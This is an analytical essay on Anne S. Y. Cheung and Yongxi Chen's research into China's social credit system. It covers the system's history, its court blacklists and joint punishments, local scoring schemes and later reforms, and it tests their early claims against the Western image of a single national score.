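# Anne S. Y. Cheung on China's social credit system and its Western image

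## What is China's social credit system?

Anne S. Y. Cheung is a law professor at the University of Hong Kong. Her university page, *Prof. Anne Cheung*, lists her fields as freedom of expression and privacy, and human rights and technology. She and the legal scholar Yongxi Chen have written two long articles on China's social credit system, *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* (2017) and *From Datafication to Data State* (2021).

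The social credit system is the Chinese state's collection of policies, databases, blacklists and local schemes for rewarding conduct officials regard as "trustworthy" and punishing conduct they regard as "untrustworthy". It does not assign every citizen a single national score, though many people outside China picture it that way. *Social Credit System in China*, En-Chia Kuo's 2024 survey for the law faculty of Goethe University Frankfurt, found scores for people's non-financial conduct in local pilot projects but none at the national level.

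### From repaying loans to obeying the law

The system began as a plan for credit reports. In the early 2000s the government wanted fewer loan defaults and a better way for lenders to judge borrowers. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, oversaw the project from 2002 to 2013. Since 2006 the bank's Credit Reference Center has pooled the loan and payment records of people and companies and issued reports on them. Cheung and Chen liken this early version to Western financial credit systems.

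Officials then widened the meaning of "credit", first to include whether traders carry out their contracts. In 2007 they added business conduct that betrays the public without necessarily breaking a contract, such as selling counterfeit goods or evading tax. By 2014 the term also covered harm to the environment, public safety and social security. The committee that coordinates the system broadened too. By Kuo's account it had 14 members in 2007, largely from economic agencies. A Party decision in 2011 widened the system's aim to social and political morality, and in 2012 the committee grew to 35 members, including the Supreme People's Court and the Party's propaganda department. By 2019 it had 46.

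China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the blueprint during this period, in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). It complained of food and drug scandals, commercial swindles, fake products, tax evasion and academic misconduct, and of how few consequences people faced for breaking trust. By 2020 it wanted basic laws and standards, credit records covering the whole of society, and working mechanisms of reward and punishment. It divided the job into four areas: government affairs, commerce, society and the courts. Government came first, which may surprise readers who think the system exists only to watch citizens. The State Council called the sincerity of officials the "crux" of the project and ordered sincerity dossiers on civil servants.

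The "credit" in the system's name is *xinyong*, a word broad enough to cover both a missed loan payment and a polluted river. The syllable *xin* carries the sense of trust, or of keeping one's word, and also appears in *chengxin* (honesty and promise-keeping), *shouxin* (keeping trust) and *shixin* (breaking it). A borrower who skips a repayment has broken a promise, and a factory that sells fake medicine has broken faith with its buyers, even though they never signed anything. By extension, a person who breaks the law has broken faith with the authorities. This last idea became doctrine in a Chinese theory of "three-dimension credit", which counts honesty, the performance of contracts and compliance with binding rules as parts of one quality.

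The language allowed "credit" to extend beyond finance but didn't require it. Cheung and Chen see this expansion as a series of responses to pressing social problems, with no coherent goal behind it. They report that a few central bank officials who had helped design the financial system questioned the theory. The national standards on credit adopted it anyway, while the national policy documents left "credit" undefined.

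Local legislatures have defined social credit. Shanghai's 2017 definition is a person's or organisation's compliance with legal duties and contracts, which on paper, at least, is narrower than "being a good person". Kuo found the same basic formula in the laws of 20 provincial-level governments. In the north-eastern province of Liaoning, the Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *Social Credit Regulations* (2026) still use a close variant.

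### Four things that share a name

Much of the confusion about social credit comes from running together four arrangements that have different owners and different consequences.

Financial credit reporting is the original part of the system, and the People's Bank still runs it. Its database holds information the bank considers relevant to whether a borrower will repay. In 2014 the Credit Reference Center developed a model for scoring credit risk, similar to the American FICO score, and commercial banks have followed or considered this model. Besides loans, the credit reports record court defaults, administrative penalties and utility payments.

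The blacklists belong to another branch, led by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Courts and regulators each keep lists of people or firms found to have committed a specified serious violation. Many other agencies then restrict the listed party in their own fields, which is called joint punishment. The NDRC supervises a separate national platform, launched in 2015, through which agencies share public credit information, which consists of penalties, licences, court defaults and other records made by public authorities.

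Agencies agreed on the joint punishments in memoranda of understanding. Kuo counts 51 national memoranda, with no new ones since 2019, and draws on a study of 41 memoranda by the legal scholar Peng Chun. Of the 226 kinds of conduct that could trigger joint punishment, 214 were already against the law and the other 12 were breaches of contract. About 91% of the punishments repeated or spelled out existing law. The remaining 9% were new burdens, such as requiring permit applicants not to be on the blacklist, and Kuo warns against neglecting them. In *Shaming the Untrustworthy and Paths to Relief in China's Social Credit System*, Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu (2023) report that those whom the authorities publicly shame as untrustworthy are overwhelmingly companies, and that almost all have broken a law or regulation or disobeyed a court order.

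Local scoring programmes come closest to the popular picture of the system. A city, county or village adds points for approved conduct, deducts them for disapproved conduct and sorts residents into ranks. At least 21 cities had such programmes in May 2019, each with its own scale and rules. Most programmes graded public order and morality as well as business conduct. High scorers typically get small favours, such as faster paperwork or cheaper public services, but few programmes set out specific punishments for low scorers. Cheung and Chen suggest that officials may have learned from Suining County, in Jiangsu Province, where an experiment that penalised low scores met public resistance in 2010.

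Sesame Credit is a voluntary commercial score run by an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, not by the state. Regulations of 2013 allow private institutions to assess people's credit under the central bank's supervision. Kuo dates a trial-licence period for commercial firms from 2015, followed by a second stage that began with a company called Baihang Credit. Sesame Credit took part in the trial but did not receive its own personal credit licence. In 2018 the central bank instead licensed Baihang, in which Sesame Credit was one of several minority shareholders. In law, a Sesame score is a private company's rating of its customers, and a low score does not put anybody on a government blacklist.

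### An unpaid judgment, step by step

The best-known punishment in the whole system is the travel ban, so it is worth following one from the beginning.

Suppose a supplier sues a shop owner over a bill of 200,000 yuan and wins. The ruling takes effect, but the shop owner pays nothing by the deadline, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment.

The court now has to decide whether the shop owner can't pay or won't. Under Supreme People's Court rules of 2013, revised in 2017, courts must list those who are able to carry out an effective judgment and refuse to do so. Someone who is simply broke should therefore stay off the list. (Whether that always happens is another matter. Cheung and Chen object that nobody who sees the label "untrustworthy" can tell hardship from evasion.)

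If the court finds that the shop owner has refused to comply with the judgment, it lists the owner as a judgment defaulter in the Supreme People's Court's public database, with name, gender, age and identity number. Some courts go further. Kuo describes defaulters' photographs on screens in railway stations, and a ringtone informing callers that they are calling someone on the court's list.

A second set of court rules, in force since 2010 and amended in 2015, restricts the debtor's "high consumption". The shop owner may not buy real estate, spend money on holidays or send a child to private school. The restrictions also commonly include bans on air and high-speed rail travel. To enforce them, the Supreme People's Court signed a memorandum with 44 other agencies, and courts send those agencies the debtors' names. Computers can match the records easily because a citizen's "social credit code"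 is the number on their identity card. When the shop owner tries to book a high-speed train, the number on the booking matches one on the list and the sale fails. The transport operators accept the court's finding without looking into the debt again.

No part of this process uses a score. The court decides whether there is an effective judgment, whether the debtor can pay, and whether the debtor has refused, and the booking system checks whether a number is on a list. These are all yes-or-no questions. Nobody has added up the shop owner's purchases, friendships or opinions, and a respected member of the community with the same unpaid judgment would also be refused a ticket. A score can come in later, since the central bank's credit reports record court defaults and a lender may well take notice, but it would be a consequence of the default and plays no part in the refusal of the ticket.

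The spending restrictions are also four years older than the Planning Outline. The social credit system adopted a method that courts were already using to get judgments paid and extended it to other regulators.

### What has changed since 2020

As the planning period ended, the central government addressed what agencies may record and punish. In a 2020 guiding opinion, the State Council's General Office called for caution, a legal basis and "list management", meaning that agencies should work from a published list and stop inventing offences and penalties of their own. The Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2025) recirculated the opinion to local offices in Chongqing in its *Notice on Forwarding the Guiding Opinions*.

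There are two such lists. The first is a catalogue of public credit information, which has 13 categories in its 2025 edition. (Kuo's list for 2022 has 12 categories; intellectual property was added later.) Under the NDRC's *Explanation of the National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025), public bodies may not put anything else into credit records unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document provides for it. The second list covers punishments. The NDRC's *Explanation of the National Basic List of Punishments for Untrustworthiness* (2025) sets out 14 measures. Some restrict rights, for example by limiting spending, leaving the country or entering an industry. Others withhold benefits such as subsidies and awards, and the rest are left to organisations outside government, such as credit-rating firms. According to GMT8 Press's *National Development and Reform Commission*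 (2026), new editions replaced both lists in April 2026, still with 13 categories and 14 measures.

These limits are real, but the central authorities can widen either list with a policy document. *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), issued by the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, narrowed that power somewhat. Any punishment that reduces a person's rights or adds to their duties now needs a basis in national or local laws or regulations, not just a policy document. The *Opinions* also allow localities to evaluate individuals' credit and use the result as a reference when granting incentives, but forbid the use of private information or "non-credit information" in these evaluations.

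The same document also expands the system by providing for new blacklists in the property market, the internet, the job market and long-term energy contracts, and by making data sharing between agencies the default. Larry Catá Backer (2025), in *The Future of a Smart Society with Chinese Marxist-Leninist Characteristics*, reads it as a more cautious way to pursue ambitions that have not shrunk since 2014. That seems about right for blacklists, but the permission to score individuals is hedged enough that "cautious" may be an understatement.

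A national statute would settle more of this, but China doesn't have one. The NDRC and other bodies published a draft law for comment in November 2022, but Kuo points out that even the draft did not clearly define social credit. The 2025 Opinions called for the law's adoption. On 17 January 2026, the page *Social Credit System Development Law* on NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, still listed it as "not yet enacted". Local lawmakers have kept legislating without it. Chaoyang's city legislature passed its regulations in June 2026, and the province approved them in July.

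People on the lists now have a clearer way off them. Under the NDRC's *Credit Repair Measures*, anyone who has corrected a violation and met the related duties may apply for credit repair, unless the rules define the case as beyond repair. Once the record is repaired, the authorities must stop publishing and sharing it and lift the punishments. The Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2026) circulated the measures in May 2026 in its *Notice on Forwarding the Credit Repair Measures*. A right to repair can't fix a problem that von Blomberg and Yu found in 2023, which is that taking a notice down does little about the copies already in news reports and elsewhere.

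The newest national project is a planned set of unified rules for evaluating companies' credit, partly to help small firms borrow. Xinhua reported the plans in *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (April 2026).

Some rural areas still score ordinary people. *Rating villagers' morality* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) describes fieldwork in ten villages in Jiande, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, where a smartphone app called Xiangcun Ding scores villagers' morality. The app depends on supervision by local government and technical support from Alibaba, although the scoring looks automatic. It also borrows from the work points of Mao's time, which older villagers would recognise, and the researchers argue that this helped people accept it. It is hard to say whether such an app is compatible with the 2025 ban on "non-credit information", because it may not count as credit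 evaluation and no national text defines credit clearly enough to settle the question.

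## How close was Cheung's first account to the Western image of a single score?

Cheung's first account was close to the Western image. In *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* (2017), she and Chen wrote that the Chinese state would compile scores for every citizen, and they took the fear of an Orwellian state seriously. But they were less sure than most journalists about how the scoring worked. Most of their article compares local data rules, and that comparison does not depend on anyone in China having received a score.

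### The image in its own words

Much of the Western picture of social credit was in print by the end of 2016. That year The Economist ran the headline "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State". *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, describes it as the most hyperbolic example of the Western coverage.

Other writers compared the system to "Nosedive", an episode of the British television series Black Mirror in which people rate one another out of five stars and anyone whose rating drops too far becomes an outcast. It's an odd comparison for a government programme, since the ratings in the episode come from other people. Business Insider's *China might create a Black Mirror-like score for each citizen* said that the government planned to merge financial, social, political and legal ratings into "one big social trustability score". Lui (2016), in *China's New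 Way of Controlling Society Will Grade You on Behavior*, written for Fortune, described a score for each person, based on day-to-day behaviour, that would probably affect everything from loans to foreign travel. Lui added, though, that the local pilots were not yet connected to a central system and used only data that was already public.

Two years later, the image appeared in a speech by the US vice president. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) spoke of an "Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" and called it the "Social Credit Score".

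The Western image of a single score combines four claims: that there is one score, that every citizen has one, that it covers all behaviour, and that penalties follow automatically when it falls. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Scores for every citizen

Cheung and Chen begin with the worry that governments using big data will capture people's entire lives, which they write "seems far from unfounded" in China. They call the rating of "each and every business entity and citizen" the system's distinctive feature. They write that by 2020 a nationwide platform would bring together all the related data, and everyone's scores in the "political-administrative, commercial, social and judicial arenas" would be compiled.

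That fully matches the "every citizen" claim. They also come close to the "all behaviour" claim, calling the system "all-encompassing" and saying that the central authorities were interested in social media use, online shopping and everyday habits.

They are less clear about whether there is a single score. "Scores" is plural, and putting four scores in one place isn't the same as adding them up. But elsewhere they ask what happens to people with "a low social credit score", which could lead a reader to picture one number for each person. Four pages after the sentence about compiled scores, they say it is unclear "whether any algorithm is involved in ratings". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier sentence, because if nobody outside the government knew whether an algorithm was involved, nobody could say that penalties followed automatically from its results.

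Unlike many journalists, Cheung and Chen also distinguished Sesame Credit from the state's system. Alibaba's score, which ran from 350 to 950 points, was voluntary, while the national system was mandatory. In November 2018, The China Project's *Social credit system* included a complaint that many media outlets were still conflating the two. Cheung and Chen did find that data passed between them, since Sesame Credit drew on government records from Shanghai and Hangzhou, among other sources. They said it was unknown how much data the companies passed back to the state.

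### Where the scores came from

The footnote to the sentence about compiled scores cites the third paragraph of the Planning Outline's introduction, which Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, has translated into English along with the rest of the Outline. There the State Council calls for more sincerity in government affairs, commerce and society, and for more credible courts. These are plainly the four "arenas", but the paragraph contains no scores, and nothing elsewhere in the Outline provides for a compiled score for each citizen. Two of the arenas would also be odd categories for scoring citizens, since "judicial credibility" is mostly about whether courts, prosecutors and police deserve the public's trust, and sincerity in government affairs is about officials keeping their word.

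Still, Cheung and Chen had some basis for the idea. The State Council wanted credit records for every natural person in the country. It also wanted to evaluate internet users' online behaviour, record their "credit rank", and blacklist people for online swindles and "rumourmongering". A rank for online conduct is close to a score. The Outline therefore supports the claim that the state meant to keep records on everyone, but not that it meant to give everyone a score.

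(Pence's quotation from the same blueprint is about half right. The State Council did write that those who break trust should "meet with difficulty at every step". His other phrase, about letting the trustworthy "roam everywhere under heaven", isn't in Creemers' translation, where the trustworthy merely receive benefits.)

Cheung and Chen may have got the scores from newspapers, which their footnotes on the system's background cite often. The Economist is their source for the points scheme in Suining County and for the number of air tickets refused to court defaulters. They cite The Wall Street Journal for the count of more than 35 local governments taking part and for the report that Shanghai had suggested scoring filial piety, for example by how often people visited their parents. Lui's magazine piece also relied on a Journal report, apparently the same one. Most of Cheung and Chen's detail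 on Sesame Credit, including the claim that friends' spending habits affect a person's score, comes from the Financial Times, the BBC and the International Business Times.

Chinese documents support the list of penalties for court defaulters and nearly all of the legal analysis. The claim about compiled scores also nominally rests on a Chinese document, since the only source cited for it is the Outline. The mistake is therefore a misreading of an official text rather than a claim taken from a headline. Press coverage may have influenced that reading, because the preceding footnote cites the Outline alongside a news story headlined "China To Use Big Data To Rate Citizens", but this is only a guess.

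The article's best evidence of actual scoring is a 2016 report in Wenhui News, a Shanghai newspaper. According to the report, the city's social credit authority had commissioned a credit-rating company to develop comprehensive scores for 24 million residents. Cheung and Chen expected Shanghai to use these scores in its joint punishments. If the report was right, Shanghai was planning something like the single score of the Western image, at least for its own residents.

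### What the local rules allowed

The article's original contribution is a legal comparison. Cheung and Chen tested local Chinese rules on public credit information against three data protection principles from guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The first is that organisations should collect personal data lawfully and fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. The second is that they should use the data only for the purposes they specified at the start, unless the person agrees or the law allows other uses. The third is that people have a right to see their own data and have mistakes corrected.

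The rules came in two legal forms. Local people's congresses pass regulations, which can give residents rights they can enforce in court. Local governments issue administrative rules, which are binding but can't create such rights.

| Place | Form and date | Publishing records on individuals | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Administrative rules, December 2015 | Authorities decide what to publish | Credit companies may get bulk access |
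| Wuxi | Regulation, December 2015 | Generally not public | Agencies must log changes to records and access to them |
| Wuhan | Administrative rules, July 2016 | Generally not public | Credit companies may get bulk access |
| Hangzhou | Administrative rules, August 2016 | Authorities decide what to publish | Credit companies may get bulk access, but private parties need a person's written consent to see unpublished records |
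| Hubei | Regulation, May 2017 | Public unless laws or regulations provide otherwise | People have a right to notice when an agency passes on a damaging record |

The rules banned the collection of genetic data, blood types, fingerprints, and information on diseases and religious beliefs. Otherwise, agencies did not need consent or have to tie a record to a particular purpose. The records covered tax evasion, unpaid fees and exam fraud, but also dodging fares on public transport and making a disturbance in a hospital. Wuxi and Hubei also let officials gather records from industry associations and the media. Only Hubei required consent for records from non-state bodies, and Shanghai's history suggests that such a requirement may not offer much protection. Earlier Shanghai rules also required consent, but the city's platform collected car rental records, overdue library notices and electricity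 payments without it.

The system did worse on the test of use, because joint punishment depends on passing records to agencies that had nothing to do with the original offence. By December 2016 the national platform had gathered records from 37 central government departments and 31 provincial-level regions. Local rules required agencies to consult such records in some decisions, including those on licences, subsidies and public contracts. Nobody had a right to object to the sharing. National measures permitted limits on what others did with a shared record, but the local rules gave the agency that passed it on no way to set them.

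Private companies were supposed to get a person's authorisation before seeing unpublished records. Cheung and Chen doubted that Sesame Credit really did so. They reasonably inferred that the company had probably already collected and processed the data, because a score appeared as soon as a user accepted the service agreement.

They were most troubled by the publication of administrative penalties. It made sense to name someone who had endangered public health. But national policy also treated deliberately evading any penalty decision as "serious" misconduct that warranted publication, however small the original offence and even though a court might later overturn the penalty. Some local rules set a five-year limit on the use of damaging records, but none controlled what other people did with a record once it was public.

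Access and correction looked better on paper. People could ask to see their records and dispute errors, and the authorities then had to check and fix them. The trouble was enforcement. Cheung and Chen counted only Shaanxi Province and the cities of Wuxi and Taizhou as having regulations that let a resident sue over these rights. (Hubei's regulation, which took effect in July 2017, is missing from that count, though they class it as the same type of law.)

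Party secrecy might override even a right set out in a regulation. In *Xie v. Education Bureau of Rugao City*, a 2011 case, a primary school teacher asked to see the file behind his dismissal in 1983 for allegedly breaking family planning policy. The bureau refused because people are forbidden to read their own "personal archives", the dossiers that schools and employers keep on them throughout their lives. The court agreed, but Cheung and Chen argue that it misapplied the law, because a newer and higher-ranking regulation on government information gave him access. Later courts in Jiangsu, Shandong and Inner Mongolia nevertheless ruled the same way. Since the Planning Outline also calls for "integrity archives" on civil servants and others, Cheung and Chen feared that officials might treat social credit records as secret too.

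They concluded that local law had largely failed to give people meaningful control over their data. That finding does not depend on there being a single score. A person can lose a licence over one false entry about an unpaid fine if the licensing office sees the entry and the person can't get it removed. The comparison covers what the rules said and only occasionally how officials applied them, so they end the article by inviting studies of law and practice together.

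### Court defaulters described as "low-scorers"

In public, Cheung and Chen emphasised the scores. In March 2017 they spoke to the German broadcaster ZDF for a documentary called "The Data Jungle". The University of Hong Kong's *Interview with Germany's National TV Station on China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a centre in Cheung's faculty, reports that they described a project to score "each and every Chinese citizen" on creditworthiness and social behaviour. They said government and private companies would both track people, creating a "panoptical" regime, meaning one in which people can never be sure they are unwatched. They also criticised the lack of legal remedies for people harmed by false or misused information. The wording is the centre's, but it is close enough to the article that the summary seems fair.

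The university's magazine, the HKU Bulletin, covered their research in January 2018. In the article, Cheung compared China to "a big data laboratory" and said there was "arguably" surveillance from every direction. Asked in effect how anyone would score filial piety, she answered, "We don't know." She said some scholars accepted the government's aim of restoring trust while others saw "the real Orwellian state", and she called the question "unresolved".

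The magazine's own wording was less careful. It reported that Cheung and Chen had found people suffering the consequences of "a low score". As evidence, it cited about five million occasions, up to August 2016, when judgment defaulters could not buy airline tickets. It then described "low-scorers" as shut out of the civil service and their children as shut out of private schools. The magazine's term "low-scorers" does not appear in any quotation from Cheung.

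Calling these people low-scorers is wrong because they were on a court's blacklist and had no score. The label makes five million refused bookings look like evidence that a national score was already running, when they were evidence that the courts' blacklist was working. It also misrepresents what these people could do, since a defaulter can read the judgment and comply with it, whereas someone with a low score would have to guess which habits had lowered it.

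The same confusion had already appeared in the 2017 article, before the magazine repeated it. Cheung and Chen wrote there that "a low social credit rating" could stop people travelling, giving judgment defaulters as the example, and blamed "a poor SCS [social credit system] score" for the civil service ban. Their footnotes for the employment and school penalties lead to a January 2016 memorandum that, by its title, applies to people who have defied a court, but their wording blurs this legal basis.

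Many others made the same mistake. Business Insider presented a list of official penalties for breaking trust as what happens "if you're a low scorer". Fortune (2019) reported that courts had by then blocked more than 17 million flights and 5 million high-speed train trips, and compared the courts' list to the falling personal rating in "Nosedive". By November 2018, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had explained in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) that there is no "score".

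Human Rights Watch (2017) described a Mr Li, who was more than 1,200 miles from home when an online booking system rejected him. He was on the top court's list over a 2015 court order that he thought he had settled. Human Rights Watch then warned about the obstacles awaiting "those with low scores". But Mr Li's problem was a record he believed was out of date, and he needed a quick way to have it checked and, if it was wrong, corrected.

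## What did Cheung say the system was by 2021, and what did she fear?

By 2021, in *From Datafication to Data State*, to which they contributed equally, Cheung and Chen described a system with three functions, two main mechanisms and a great variety of local experiments. They no longer described a project to compile scores for everyone, but their fears had not lessened. They argued that the parts could grow together into a new form of government, the "data state", and some of their sentences read as if it already existed.

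They wrote only about the system's effects on citizens, which is reasonable for an article about personal autonomy. They set aside its goals for honest officials and credible courts, and its treatment of companies, which courts and regulators also blacklist.

### Three functions and two mechanisms

The first function is financial credit rating, which helps lenders judge whether a borrower will repay. The second, "market regulation and social governance", concerns whether people obey laws and court orders and keep their contracts. The third is promoting values that the state endorses. In 2012 the Party made *chengxin*, or honesty and promise-keeping, one of its twelve "core socialist values". A 2016 national policy then made social credit a tool for discouraging conduct that goes against those values.

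Cheung and Chen call the second kind of judgment "trustworthiness evaluation" and the third "integrity assessment", because obeying the law differs from living up to official morality. For integrity assessment, the central government has ordered dossiers on students and credit records on professionals such as lawyers, doctors and accountants. These groups include many people, but far from the whole population.

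The first mechanism is joint punishment, together with corresponding rewards. Officials mainly use the punishments to enforce rules and the rewards to encourage morality. Since 2017, national policy has generally divided recorded misconduct into two classes. Blacklisted conduct brings restrictions from many agencies at once, while conduct "warranting attention" only brings closer monitoring by the relevant regulator. Rewards go to people on "redlists", which expanded between 2016 and 2018 to include outstanding young volunteers and major donors to poverty relief. They might get easier paperwork, an advantage in public services or a better chance of winning a prize.

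Officials adapted the blacklists to their current concerns. In spring 2020, many provinces began blacklisting people who had hidden their contact with suspected COVID-19 patients or evaded quarantine.

The second mechanism is a state-run data infrastructure made up of the central bank's financial database and the NDRC's platform for public credit information. The platform stores records, checks blacklists against redlists, and automatically sends names to the agencies that carry out joint punishment.

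### Neither a single score nor a patchwork

Cheung and Chen's own evidence counts against a single national score, because local results could not be combined into a meaningful number. The scoring programmes in at least 21 cities had no common scale. A few followed the American FICO model for rating borrowers, while more invented their own indicators. What counted as breaking trust also varied between local programmes, including some that used no points. Rongcheng, in Shandong Province, included improper conduct while petitioning the authorities, Beijing included unruly behaviour on the subway, and Yulin, in Shaanxi Province, included breaches of professional ethics.

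The rewards for high scores were modest, and fixed punishments for low scores were rare. The system Cheung and Chen described had no algorithm that rated people's whole lives. They also concluded that only the financial function used big data analytics, and that it did so "to a limited extent".

Even so, Cheung and Chen refused to call the system "simply a patchwork of uncoordinated building blocks". The national memoranda on joint punishment, more than fifty by October 2020, each covered a particular industry or field of regulation. Agencies had common platforms for exchanging records. They matched these records by identity number, which also linked to a person's tax, social insurance and household registration data. Cheung and Chen judged that the state appeared to have met the Planning Outline's targets for institutions and infrastructure by the end of 2020.

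They were right to hold both views, because cities can impose the same punishments without sharing a score. A railway company can turn away a debtor listed by a court in a distant city without knowing how either city scores its residents.

### Conduct without its context

They first object that the system judges conduct without its context. Credit ordinarily means trust between particular parties, such as a bank and a borrower. Cheung and Chen argue that the state has replaced this with its own trust in its citizens, and has put very different faults under one label. Someone who sells fake goods has deceived people, but someone who is careless about fire exits may still repay debts reliably. Officials nonetheless treat fire safety failures and violations of tourism rules as "trust-breaking" too, even where nobody has lied or broken a promise.

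The label can then affect people in situations where it provides no useful information. The State Council encouraged authorities to "guide" banks towards charging untrustworthy parties higher interest. Since the state owns or controls most Chinese financial institutions, they often have to treat such guidance as an order. The central bank tried to keep moral judgments separate from financial ones, while the NDRC was eager to combine them. The NDRC's position has some merit, because a factory facing heavy fines for pollution may well struggle to repay a loan. But the lender can learn this from the fines themselves, without the "untrustworthy" label.

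Cheung and Chen apply the same criticism to local scores. Traffic penalty points measure how someone drives, whereas a city's citizen score is supposed to measure the "whole being" of a person. This argument is hard to rebut on fairness but weaker as an account of harm, because bad marks had the fewest consequences in the scoring programmes.

### Punishment by matching lists

The second objection is to joint punishment, which Cheung and Chen call semi-automated and disproportionate. Other agencies act on a blacklisting without weighing the facts under their own laws, as when the debtor was refused a train ticket. Because their restrictions depend on the blacklisting, they can be unrelated to how serious the original offence was.

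The best-known example is a 2018 notice that kept several kinds of people off high-speed trains, including those who had refused to pay court-ordered debts, those punished for smoking in railway carriages, and those in charge of hospitals and pharmacies that had violated social security service agreements. Cheung and Chen doubt that these people are equally to blame. According to its title, the notice imposes its bans for "a given period", so a full comparison would need to include how long each ban lasts. The smoker's ban is at least related to trains. Another memorandum bars people from obtaining trusted-trader status for a business from the customs authority if they lied about being related by blood to their spouse when they registered their marriage.

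The harshest rule keeps judgment defaulters' children out of expensive private schools. Courts in some cities have advised schools to check applicants' parents against the list. Officials say the rule stops debtors from moving money out of their creditors' reach. They have a point, since a parent who can afford high fees can probably pay something towards a debt. But the child loses a school place because of a parent's conduct, and Cheung and Chen compare this to the "guilt by kinship" of China's political campaigns from the 1950s to the 1970s.

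Fieldwork in Shanghai supports much of the complaint about automation. Zuo (2024), in *Automated law enforcement*, reports interviews from April 2021 with 15 people, including two judges, a local legislator and several officials. All of them worked on the system or close to it, so the interviews leave out the debtors' side. The judges called the enforcement "very rigid". After a court lists someone, the Supreme People's Court in Beijing controls the spending restrictions automatically, and local judges can't adjust the details. The judges pointed out that a company whose business is suddenly restricted will be even less able to repay. Some courts in Hangzhou were vouching for debtors so the debtors could keep trading.

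A debtor turned away at a station can't contest the listing there and has to apply to the court that made it. That court has 15 days to review the request. If it refuses, the debtor has ten days to apply to a higher court, which has another 15 days to review it. Enforcement continues in the meantime.

Zuo also found problems at an earlier stage, which isn't automated, when judges decide whether a debtor is refusing to pay. Judges have wide discretion, and most listings give a vague catch-all reason with limited evidence. A senior official complained that when judges can't enforce a case they "just throw it" into the list. Cheung and Chen worried that automation takes discretion away from the agencies that punish. The Shanghai interviews suggest that it also makes judges careless with the discretion they keep, since listing a debtor is much easier than looking for the debtor's money. The official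 proposed making whoever lists people legally responsible for removing them too, which seems more useful than changing the software.

Later rules answer only part of the objection. Cheung and Chen already knew of the State Council's December 2020 instruction that punishments should be proportionate, but doubted that it would achieve much while joint punishment remained the core of the system. The later list of permitted measures and the 2025 requirement for a legal basis make it harder for agencies to invent punishments, but they don't make authorised punishments milder. A rule barring a child from private school, for example, could still meet the legal-basis requirement.

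Peng Chun found that most joint punishments only repeated or spelled out existing law, so legality may have been the smaller problem. Cheung and Chen's warning that the system could displace law therefore looks overstated, at least for joint punishment. Their complaint about severity still holds, because several lawful restrictions can together be excessive.

### The data state

Cheung and Chen defined a data state as a form of government that uses data to monitor, evaluate and control people comprehensively, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. They argued that China would probably become a data state if the system's three functions were fully integrated and officials joined them seamlessly to other surveillance and data programmes, though they did not claim it already was one. Under those conditions, they argued, the "data self" would come to dominate the "bio-self".

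The data self is the identity that a system builds from a person's records, and the bio-self is the living person. Anyone with a bank account has a data self. The danger comes when officials and lenders treat the records as if they were the person, and people start arranging their lives to suit the records.

An app in Shouguang, a city in Shandong, illustrates Cheung and Chen's point. Users earn points by reading ideological material and doing well in quizzes, and can exchange them for cheaper loans from local banks. Reading Party texts is no evidence that someone will repay a loan. The app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020, and Cheung and Chen thought this probably showed that people were keen to improve their credit profiles. That inference is weak, because people may have signed up for other reasons, including pressure from an employer.

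They think people cannot really escape the system by gaming it, because officials can change how much each activity counts. People who chase points therefore become more dependent on whoever sets the rules. A 2019 policy allowed people to repair their credit partly through charity and unpaid service, which is easier for those with money and connections.

There is stronger evidence for the second condition than the app. China's "grid management system" divides neighbourhoods into small units, where local staff provide services, collect information about residents and look for risks to social stability. Some cities had connected it to social credit, so that residents' credit records went automatically to the agencies policing the grid. In 2021 Shanghai and Zhejiang planned to integrate the two further and use big data to warn of unrest. China also had real-name registration for phones and online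 accounts, and payment apps that record where people spend their money, so the tools and data needed for a data state were clearly available.

Cheung and Chen also addressed readers in democracies. They thought other countries were unlikely to copy China's system, but feared that they might end up with something similar because people give companies their data in return for convenience and governments later obtain it. The article borrows the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's term "digital panopticon", a surveillance prison that people help to build by exposing their own lives. It also cites a report that at least 27 governments were using telecommunications data to track people's movements during the pandemic. Cheung and Chen conceded that the West differs in an important way, because a person there may have several data identities, often incomplete or wrong, which makes any one of them less likely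 to dominate.

### From "may" to "is"

Cheung and Chen state the conditions clearly in the article's introduction and conclusion, but less clearly in between. In the section on the data self, they write that data selves "have become determinative" of the opportunities people get and that resistance "is impractical". When they turn to the West, they say they have "observed the dominance of the data self over the bio-self" in China, although they had only argued that it would follow if the system developed in a certain way.

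They also forecast "citizenship being defined by scoring", which is odd because the system's scores mostly earned people small favours. The forecast sounds more like their 2017 article.

The present tense is accurate for judgment defaulters, whose records do determine whether they can board a high-speed train. Zuo gives the number of listed debtors as 7,503,034 in late June 2022, about 0.5% of the population. (Zuo prints 0.05% because of a misplaced decimal point.) It is a mistake to generalize from these people to all Chinese citizens.

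Such a group may even have a maximum size. The senior official in Shanghai thought that blacklisting even 3% to 5% of the population would be too much, because people would get used to the label and stop fearing it. If so, the data self loses some of its power over the bio-self when too many people have a bad data self.

### How unified are the databases?

Cheung and Chen describe the data self as a "comprehensive, continually updated profile" that the state compiles. Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, found little that fits this description in more than 400 Chinese documents. Records may stay inside the agency that made them, and the databases are split between fields and levels of government. Methods for evaluating individuals also vary. Some add points for bad behaviour, some deduct them, and others assign a grade from A to E. Many evaluations are periodic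 and don't track behaviour in real time.

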